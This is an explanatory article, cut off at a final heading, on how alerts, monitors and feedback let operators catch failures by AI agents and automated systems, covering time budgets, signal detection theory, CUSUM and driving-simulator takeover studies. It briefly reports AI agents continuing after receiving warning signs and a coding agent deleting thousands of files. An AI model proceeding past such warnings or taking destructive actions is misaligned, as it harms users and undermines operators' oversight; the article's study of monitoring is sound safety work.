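# Alerts and feedback that warn AI agents and human operators of unexpected outcomes

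## What an alert must do between an unexpected outcome and a recovery

Alerts and feedback warn an automated system, or the person in charge of it, that an action has not had its intended result. Engineers and psychologists worked on this problem for decades in cockpits, control rooms and chemical plants before it arose in artificial intelligence. It matters there now because AI systems, besides producing text, delete files, buy goods and change live software, often with nobody watching each step.

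An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, a computer or a machine, and sees some of their results. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly and adds that the actions serve goals a user has specified. An *operator* is a person who is responsible for a running system and can step in, such as a driver, nurse, air traffic controller or the developer who set a coding agent to work. *Feedback* is any information about the result of an action that reaches whoever took it.

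An *alert*, or alarm, is a signal that calls for a response because something has gone wrong or soon may. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands report in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?* that the International Society of Automation reserves the word for conditions "requiring a timely response", so a lamp that nobody ever needs to act on is an indicator, not an alarm. A *monitor* is a program, separate from the agent, that watches the agent's behaviour and raises alerts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes some monitors that can also either halt the agent themselves or pass the case to a person.

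*Onset* is the moment a failure begins, whether or not anyone has noticed, and *recovery* is the return to a safe or correct state by correcting, undoing or stopping the action. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked both points in 1,259 recorded runs of AI agents working in browsers and desktop programs. In one run, an agent looking up a flight on an airline's site selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and typed "SEA" into the address bar at step 4. It recognised the mistake at step 5 and resumed the search on the airline's site at step 8.

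### From onset to recovery

In that run the agent did every step itself. When a person has to fix the problem, the process has more steps and can fail at any of them.

First, a sensor, monitor or person has to detect a sign of the failure. The *detection delay* is the time from the failure's onset to the first alert, and it can be negative because some monitors predict failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot control, measured this delay as a share of the run's length. Its own monitor raised alarms slightly before the failure began. A competing monitor was late in three of four settings, and in one of those its delay averaged 27% of the run.

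The alert then has to reach someone who can act on it. If the system only records the problem in a log file that nobody opens, the result is a *silent failure*, one whose signal never reaches anyone in a usable form. After the alert is delivered, the operator must notice it, which takes time if they are asleep, driving or watching six other screens. The operator then diagnoses the problem, working out what is wrong and what to do about it. Only after that do they intervene, for example by pressing pause, taking the wheel or revoking the agent's access. Recovery follows the intervention.

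An AI agent may notice a warning sign and still not act on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents stop when a tool result reveals a reason to stop, such as conflicting evidence or a new risk. In 74% of the runs that failed, the agent had already received a result containing the warning sign but went ahead anyway.

Wang and colleagues derived their classification from 695 publicly reported incidents. It includes four failures that can follow an error, and these correspond almost one to one to the links above: nobody notices the error before it spreads, people can see it but have no chance to stop it, they try to stop it and fail, or they cannot undo the damage. The counts cover only incidents that reached the press and incident databases, so they cannot show which link fails most often in ordinary use.

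Agents correct many errors without the whole chain. Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 without help, typically within two or three steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent never visibly recognized the error. A person called in for one of the 725 would often have found it already corrected. But some recoveries took up to 78 steps, and nearly half of the errors stayed unresolved.

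### The time condition

An alert leads to recovery only if the steps fit into the time available. Counting from onset:

detection + delivery + noticing + diagnosis + intervention < time until the harm is irreversible

The *time budget* is the part of the right-hand side that remains after the alert is sent. Repairs can usually wait until the intervention has stopped the damage. If the repair itself has a deadline, as when a pilot pulls an aircraft out of a dive, the sum also includes the time it takes.

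The delays before an operator acts can add up to more time than the operator has. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 100 files a second from a store of 10,000, so all of them are gone in 100 seconds. The monitor takes 20 seconds to detect the deletion, and the operator takes 60 seconds to see the message and another 60 to understand it. Even if delivering the message and pressing the stop button take no time, the operator acts at 140 seconds, 40 seconds after the last file is deleted.

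| Arrangement | Deletion stopped at | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sees the message, diagnoses, then stops the agent | 140 s (too late) | 10,000 |
| The same, with a monitor that detects the failure instantly | 120 s (too late) | 10,000 |
| Operator stops the agent on seeing the message and diagnoses afterwards | 80 s | 8,000 |
| The alert itself pauses the agent | 20 s | 2,000 |

Even a perfect monitor would have saved no files here, because the two human steps alone take more than 100 seconds. If the alert pauses the agent, the operator can spend the same two minutes reading and thinking while 8,000 files remain untouched. However, every false alarm then interrupts healthy work, and the method requires a system that can safely stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot. The invented speed is, if anything, low. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a developer's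 account of a coding agent that worked more than four times as fast.

With backups, the harm in the example would be reversible until the last copy was gone. Partnership on AI lists reversibility as one of three factors that determine how much failure detection an agent needs. The other two are the stakes of its actions and how much freedom its design allows, such as lasting memory or a free choice of tools. Sent messages, money transfers and deleted records are among the least reversible actions, and work in a test environment is among the most reversible.

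Chemical engineers calculate the budget before they build. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the "process safety time" by taking the gap between the alarm setting and the value at which the hazard occurs, and dividing it by the rate of change:

process safety time = (hazard value − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

One of the three faults that Akintoye and Harrow simulated involves a gas compressor that normally discharges at 62 °C, with an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 8 degrees a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have five minutes after the alarm before it reached the design limit. In the simulations, each fault left far less than the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends for a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm to the operator could not count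 as an effective layer of protection in any of the three cases. The international standard they cite measures the available time from the failure, whereas their formula measures it from the alarm. The difference is the detection delay, here the time the gas takes to warm from 62 to 80 °C, so anyone comparing published time budgets has to check which starting point the figures use.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), written for its fire safety reviews, divides the time an operator needs into diagnosis time and implementation time. Implementation includes fetching equipment, walking to the right valve and checking that the action worked. The report also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is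 feasible, but not that it is reliable. Because the time required and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next, an operator with ten seconds to spare on average may still be late quite often. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) frames the question as how likely the time required is to exceed the time available.

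Researchers can find a robot's deadline for recovery by experiment. *RESCUE* (2026) restarts a failed run from a series of saved checkpoints to find the latest point from which the task could still have succeeded, then compares that point with the moment a monitor raised its alarm.

### Channels

An agent learns about its actions from return values (the data a tool sends back), error messages, the results of tests it runs, and changes on the screen. All of these can be accurate without revealing the failure. In the invented example, every deletion returns "success" because the command worked, even though it deleted a file that should have been kept. An alert can arrive through the same channels. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a program that checks for signs such as repeated identical tool calls or destructive actions that do not fit the task, and appends a correction to the tool's result.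 The agent receives the correction almost immediately, before its next decision.

Alerts can reach human operators through displays, sounds, vibration, written messages, and pages (calls to the phone or beeper of whoever is on duty). Aviation has the most explicit rules for using them. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, a US rule for large aircraft in force since 2011, requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide on the right action, if any. A "warning" calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response, a "caution" for immediate awareness and a later response, and an "advisory" for awareness and possibly a later response. Warnings and cautions must use at least two of the senses of hearing, sight, and touch. An alert must also disappear when the condition ends.

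The operator of a coding agent usually has much less than this. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that the agent does everything from interpreting the request to carrying out the chosen command inside one chat window, where it looks to the operator like a single turn.

### Why supervisors lose track

The long human delays in the example come from the job operators are given, not from laziness. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore need an automatic alarm to monitor the machine, and then someone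 has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Making operators keep a log helps little, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

Taking over is even harder, because manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without practice. Bainbridge also noted that operators need a picture of the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture, but an operator summoned by an alarm has to decide without it. Automation can also leave the operator less time to respond, because a controller that keeps correcting for a fault hides the trend until it can correct no further. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds. These failures need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure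 are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted most of these observations but drew a different conclusion. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that the trouble people blame on too much automation comes from poor feedback. In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Norman asked the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead, which from the captain's point of view is also automation. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

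Norman's best evidence is a crash that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer made the required callouts and got no reply, but suspected nothing because this captain rarely replied. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

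In all these cases the information was available. The 747's autopilot physically turned the control wheel, where anyone could have seen it. In an informal NASA simulator replay of another incident, a fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. Norman thought instruments that each sound a buzzer at a single threshold were part of the problem, so he did not see more alarms as the answer. He thought operators needed continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the comments a good crew exchanges, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it in general. Designers had little reason to try, because the automation works without such feedback.

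The Cape Cod crash shows that poor feedback alone can cause an accident, but not that good feedback would make heavy automation harmless. Later research suggests it would not. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites studies in which more automation improved routine performance but made operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. Displays that show the system's workings tend to help, though not consistently. A defender of Norman could answer that highly automated systems often give their operators less feedback, so the effects of automation and poor feedback are hard to separate. But in a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarized the old paper as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. That is very close to Bainbridge's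 position, and better displays can at most partly solve the problem.

Agents built on language models can now produce the running commentary that Norman wanted, but the difficulty now is for people to take it in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists overload from long and complex agent output as a hazard of oversight, along with fatigue and overreliance. It also extends Bainbridge's irony by arguing that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on.

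### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether earlier or better alerts lead to more recoveries is very uneven. Mathematical theory can establish how false alarms, missed failures and delay trade off, given assumptions about the signal. Driving simulators and laboratory tasks let researchers vary one thing, such as how early a warning comes, and measure its effect, but participants know that nobody will be hurt. Tests of AI agents and their monitors offer many repeatable runs in which researchers can identify when a failure began, but the results go out of date quickly as models change. Experiments with people who supervise agents can measure how long they take to notice and diagnose a problem, which those tests leave out.

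Randomised hospital trials come closest to a direct answer because they can show whether an alert changes what happens to patients. Records from systems in service show how often alerts sound and how people respond in ordinary work, but usually without a comparison group. Accident investigations can trace a single failure almost second by second and identify which step went wrong. They provide little evidence of how often warnings succeed, because when an alert works there is seldom an accident to investigate.

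## Theory: false alarms, missed failures and delay

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of alerts, began with radio receivers. In 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out how well a receiver can detect a weak signal in noise, and psychologists soon applied the same analysis to human observers. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) write in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that one advantage of the theory is that it measures people, machines and the two working together on one scale. The theory also explains how a monitor can do very well in testing and then send its operator almost nothing but false alarms.

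### Two overlapping distributions

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the idea using glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. To treat like cases alike, a doctor has to pick a threshold, say 30, and call every eye at or above it diseased. Any threshold between 10 and 40 will leave some healthy eyes above it and some diseased eyes below it.

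The same problem arises for a monitor that gives each run of an AI agent a suspicion score. An alert on a failing run is a hit, a failing run without an alert is a miss, and an alert on a healthy run is a false alarm. The *hit rate* is the share of failing runs that trigger an alert, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs that do.

Moving the threshold raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, a radiologist reading mammograms who orders further tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% would catch 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women, without changing the radiologist's ability to tell the two groups apart.

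One measure of that ability is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, the two mammogram thresholds give almost the same d′, 1.68 and 1.64. Another common measure is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Researchers who test monitors usually call this area AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

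### Why most alerts about rare failures are wrong

Neither measure depends on how common failures are, but the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right, depends heavily on it. An operator who has just received an alert wants to know this value.

Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. With normal distributions its AUROC would be 0.99, close to perfect. Over a million runs it would produce these results:

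| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Healthy runs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alerts are right, or about 1.9%. Writing p for the share of runs that fail (the base rate), H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

The formula is easier to use as odds:

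right alerts ÷ wrong alerts = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (H ÷ F)

Here the odds that an alert is right are 1/999 × 19, or about one right alert for every 53 wrong ones. Catching every failure would raise the share of right alerts only from 1.87% to 1.96%. For half the alerts to be right, H ÷ F has to reach 999, so with the hit rate still at 95%, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, alerts from a monitor with a high hit rate are right about half the time when its false alarm rate roughly equals the failure rate.

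Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate would mostly warn of crashes that were not about to happen. They granted that engineers had cheap and reliable radars, sensors with little noise, and accurate algorithms for particular types of crash. They also pointed out that experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

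In a more extreme case, the FAA considered a luggage scanner that would detect 95% of plastic explosives and raise a false alarm on 5% of bags without them, the same rates as the invented monitor. Swets and colleagues report an analyst's estimate that the scanner would produce five million false alarms for each real bomb. By the odds formula, that implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

The base rate also makes test results easy to misread. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a laboratory quality-control task in which half of the products were faulty and 90% of the system's alarms were right. If one product in 1,000 had been faulty, fewer than 1% of the same system's alarms would have been right. Samples in which half the items are faulty are efficient for measuring hit and false alarm rates, but the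 share of alerts that will be right in service has to be recalculated with the failure rate found there.

An alert that is right 1.9% of the time is still informative. It raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.1% to 1.9%, while the absence of an alert lowers it to about one in 19,000. An operator who can check a run in ten seconds may want such alerts. If each check takes an hour, or each alert stops a factory, the operator will probably want far fewer.

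### Choosing the threshold by cost

The obvious response to too many false alarms is to raise the threshold. How far to raise it depends on what the errors cost, and Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a formula for the best setting. The formula uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a given score comes from failing runs than from healthy ones. Swets and colleagues state the rule in this form: raise an alert when the likelihood ratio is at least

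((1 − p) ÷ p) × (benefit of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

The formula is given without its algebra, but the reasoning is short. On a healthy run, an alert loses the benefit of a correct silence and adds the cost of a false alarm. On a failing run, it gains the benefit of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. An alert is worth raising when the gain on a failing run, weighted by the chance that the run is failing, is larger than the loss on a healthy run, weighted by the chance that the run is healthy. The odds of failure after seeing the score are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting that product into the comparison and rearranging gives the formula.

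Suppose each false alarm wastes $10 of the operator's time and each missed failure loses $5,000 that an alert would have saved. If one run in 1,000 fails, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of about 2 (999 × 10 ÷ 5,000). The table compares this setting with two others for the same monitor, with scores in standard deviations above the average healthy run.

| Threshold (score) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts that are right | Cost per 1,000 runs |
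|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% | $750 |
| 1.86 (lowest cost) | 92% | 3.2% | 2.8% | $700 |
| 3.29 | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | $2,500 |

With no monitor, the cost would be $5,000. At the cheapest setting, 97% of alerts are still false alarms, because spending $10 to check a run is worthwhile whenever the chance of saving $5,000 is above 0.2%. So a low share of correct alerts doesn't by itself prove that the threshold is badly set.

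In the last row, the designer makes half the alerts correct by adjusting only the threshold, and the monitor misses half the failures. That threshold would be the best choice only if a missed failure were about four and a half times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 500 times as bad. Making half the alerts correct while keeping the 95% hit rate would take a better monitor, with a d′ of about 4.7 instead of 3.3.

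People often set alarm thresholds without stating how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. A device that sounds all the time would meet such a specification. Swets and colleagues also describe officials asking whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute the many false alarms in most safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible.

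People who set a threshold are easier to criticise if they state how they weigh false alarms against missed failures. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one violent patient. They argue that any threshold implies such a weighting, and that other people can correct it only if they can see it.

### Adding up evidence over time

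So far the monitor has judged each run once. Repeating the check can make its alerts much more reliable, even with the same sensor. Suppose a second check with the same 95% and 5% rates follows every alert, and its errors are independent of the first check's. This multiplies the odds that an alert is right by 19 again, so about 27% of the alerts that pass both checks are right. After a third such check, the figure is 87%. However, requiring an alert to pass all three checks means that the monitor misses 14% of the failures and reports the rest later.

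Most monitors receive a stream of readings anyway, one for each step the agent takes or each second the machine runs. The statistician Walter Shewhart devised the simplest way to watch such a stream, the control chart, for factory quality control. It raises an alarm as soon as one reading falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain its weakness: because it ignores all earlier readings, it can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the readings up instead. His rule, known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), can be written as:

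S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t), the surprise at step t, is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its healthy average. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, because a negative sum built up over a long healthy period could hide a later failure. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents, using the error in predicting the agent's next step as the surprise.

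With k = 0.75 and a threshold of 4.5, the table shows how S changes after a failure that raises every reading by 1.5 standard deviations, and after a single reading of 3 followed by normal ones. It omits random noise for simplicity.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, lasting shift of 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.50 (alarm) |
| S, one shock of 3 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

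A Shewhart chart with its limit at 3 would instead raise an alarm at the shock and take about 15 steps on average to catch the lasting shift, because only one shifted reading in 15 is above the limit. It would also raise a false alarm about once every 740 healthy steps. With ordinary noise, CUSUM at these settings takes about seven steps to catch the shift and raises a false alarm roughly once every 4,000 steps.

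When the readings are normally distributed and a failure raises them by a known amount, the allowance k should be half that amount, or 0.75 for a shift of 1.5. This value comes from a more general form of the rule, given by Veeravalli and Banerjee, which adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at each step and reduces to the form above under these conditions. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so CUSUM repeats the calculation for the second and third checks at every step.

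The same allowance works poorly for smaller failures. A shift of 0.5 is less than k, so S tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm sounds only when noise pushes S over the threshold, after about 100 steps. CUSUM is also slow to react to a failure that does all its damage at once. When S is at zero, a single reading has to be 5.25 standard deviations above average to set off the alarm. If an agent can send money in one step, a designer needs a separate rule that checks that step on its own, preferably before it happens.

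### The price of fewer false alarms

Raising the CUSUM threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. The exchange is surprisingly favourable. When false alarms are already rare, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between them. Making them M times rarer adds approximately

ln(M) ÷ D steps

to the delay, where D is the average amount of evidence that one step provides after the failure begins. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) For normal readings, D is half the square of the shift. With a shift of 1.5, D is 1.125. Since ln(1,000) is 6.9, a thousand times fewer false alarms cost about six extra steps. The threshold roughly doubles, from 4.5 to 9.1, and so does the delay: in the noise-free example, the alarm sounds at step 13 instead of step 6.

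Veeravalli and Banerjee report simulations of the Shiryaev rule, which is similar to CUSUM but also takes into account how likely a failure is to begin at each step. With a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay was 13.9 steps when the chance of a false alarm was 0.56%. Cutting that chance to a thousandth of its value raised the delay to 27.6 steps, again about double.

No rule can do much better than CUSUM under the same assumptions. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged rules by their delay in the worst case, when the failure begins at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable earlier readings. For CUSUM, this happens when the failure begins with S at zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. According to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes*,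 Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal for any finite limit on the false alarm rate.

Detection delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the number of false alarms allowed. D depends on the square of the shift, so a failure that moves the readings half as much takes about four times as long to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small for a person to see in a plot of the readings. The Shiryaev rule detected it, but only after about 500 steps. Designers who want earlier alerts will therefore usually gain more from choosing a signal that responds strongly to the failure than from adjusting the threshold.

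Waiting a few more steps before alerting can greatly increase the share of alerts that are right. Suppose each run lasts 50 steps, one run in 1,000 fails, and failures begin early enough for the monitor to catch them all. With one false alarm every 4,000 steps, about 7% of alerts are right. Waiting six more steps to make false alarms a thousand times rarer raises that share to about 99%. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much time there is to respond. In the earlier example of an agent deleting 100 files a second, another 600 files would be lost if the monitor took one reading a second and paused the agent automatically. For an agent drafting a report, six more steps might do no harm.

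The 99% is a best case, because it assumes that false alarms come from independent random noise, which tends to cancel out over time. In practice, many false alarms have lasting causes. A healthy agent doing an unusual job may look strange for 20 steps in a row, and adding up 20 strange readings makes a false alarm more likely. Waiting longer doesn't help in that case, so the monitor needs information that distinguishes an unusual job from a failing one.

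### People and failures that do not fit the model

The cost formula assigns each false alarm a fixed cost, such as the $10 above, but false alarms also make operators respond more slowly to later alerts or ignore some of them. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured this effect in the laboratory. The effect can reverse the ranking of two thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator acts on 90% of alerts when half of them are correct, but on only 40% when 2% are correct. The operator would then act on 45% of failures under the strict setting in the cost table, but on only 38% under the lenient one, even though it detects nearly twice as many.

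A better calculation would treat the monitor and the operator as two detectors in a row, as Sorkin and Woods did in 1985. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites their result that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is relatively low. The best threshold for the whole system can therefore be stricter than the best threshold for the monitor alone. The rate at which people stop responding has to be measured in experiments because it cannot be derived from theory.

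False alarms also come in different kinds. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish collision warnings that sound at random, for no reason the driver can find, from warnings about situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. Signal detection theory counts both as false alarms, but they affected drivers differently. Drivers can at least see what triggered the second kind.

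The line between a healthy case and a failure is often blurred. Under the rules that Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock quote, two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller handling many climbing and descending aircraft may see some urgency in a pair 8 miles apart, and may have no concern about another pair 6 miles apart in level cruise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock therefore propose rating the degree to which each event counts as a failure, from 0 to 1, so that an alert can be partly a hit and partly a false alarm. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which correct many of their own errors. Whether an alert about such an error is counted as a hit or a false alarm can change a monitor's measured performance considerably.

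The optimality proofs for CUSUM also assume that the designer knows how the readings are distributed before and after the failure. Neither distribution stays fixed for long in AI agents. A new type of failure may barely change the signals that revealed earlier types, and replacing the underlying model changes what healthy behaviour looks like. When Dubey set a monitor's threshold using healthy runs of one language model and then applied the monitor to another model doing the same task, the AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on the second model's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.89.

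## Driving simulator studies: how early a warning must come

Many measurements of how long people need after an alert come from driving simulators. These studies simulate cars that drive themselves under some conditions while the driver reads or plays a game. When such a car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a *takeover request*, an alert for the driver to resume control. The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car reaches the obstacle or the end of the stretch of road it can handle.

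In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits in a self-driving simulator and works on a distracting task until the takeover request comes. Researchers record the *takeover time*, from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking. A movement commonly counts as deliberate if it reaches 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel, because smaller movements may only steady the car. They also rate the manoeuvre, for example by how hard the volunteer brakes or swerves and whether they check the mirrors first.

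### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!*, a 2013 study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds in a BMW simulator. The 32 volunteers, all BMW employees, did a visual task on a screen while the automated car travelled at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same route manually without a warning. After exclusions, 28 people remained in the automated groups and 13 in the manual group.

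Drivers warned 5 seconds ahead first braked or steered after 2.1 seconds on average, while those warned 7 seconds ahead did so after 2.9 seconds. The 7-second group therefore took 0.8 seconds longer to react but still had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Drivers in that group also braked less often and checked their mirrors and blind spots more. Three people in the 5-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

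Drivers taking over from automation reached an average peak acceleration of 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds of warning and 5.7 m/s² with 7 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant in groups of 15 and 13. The manual drivers reached only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². Even with 7 seconds, most drivers taking over from automation changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

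Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The 7-second drivers had 4.1 seconds left when they acted, while the manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead had about 3.8, excluding one who moved before the crash was visible. Yet the 7-second drivers' peak acceleration was twice that of the manual drivers. Two more seconds of warning did not make up for the advantage the manual drivers had from watching the road all along.

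### What makes drivers slow

Takeover times varied widely across other experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected mean takeover times from 129 studies. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, according to a later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

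To find out what lay behind the spread, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and fitted a model that combined the two. All three methods linked faster takeovers to:

- a more urgent situation
- having no handheld device and no visual task
- an earlier takeover in the same experiment
- a request by sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one or none

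Comparisons within a study are better evidence of cause than comparisons between studies, because the simulator and most other conditions stay the same. Age had no consistent effect.

The benefit of sound can be modest. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual takeover request and 2.11 seconds when it came with a sound. Practice may matter more for interpreting the research. A volunteer who has already taken over twice that morning is better prepared than a commuter who has had no request for months, so averages over repeated takeovers probably overstate how well ordinary drivers would respond.

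### Slower but better

Drivers who are warned earlier usually take longer to act but still have more time left for the manoeuvre. The table uses mean takeover times that Liang and colleagues report for the BMW experiment and for two later ones, by Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024).

| Experiment | Speed | Warning | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
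| | | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 64 km/h | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In most simulator studies, the hazard appears together with the takeover request, and the automation keeps driving until the driver steers or brakes. Takeover time therefore measures when drivers chose to act, which may be later than when they became able to. With 10 seconds of warning instead of 5, a driver can look around first rather than having to brake at once. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) cites a review which found that each extra second of warning adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. Another review, cited in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer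 and colleagues), found that drivers take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. A quick takeover can be a bad sign, because quick takeovers tend to come with harsher braking and swerving and somewhat more crashes.

There is less agreement on how much warning is enough, and the experiments in the Delft review recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtract the average takeover time from each recommendation and get a mean margin of 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. That margin may be too small, because in eight of the eleven experiments they list, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that tests only 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can't show whether 12 seconds would be better.

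Liang and colleagues also argue that a warning can come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm or find it inefficient. The evidence for this is weaker. One experiment tested warnings of up to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, but in another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and adds a margin. The car's sensors must still detect hazards far enough ahead. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds, so slowing down may be the easiest way to give the driver more time.

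### The slow drivers behind the average

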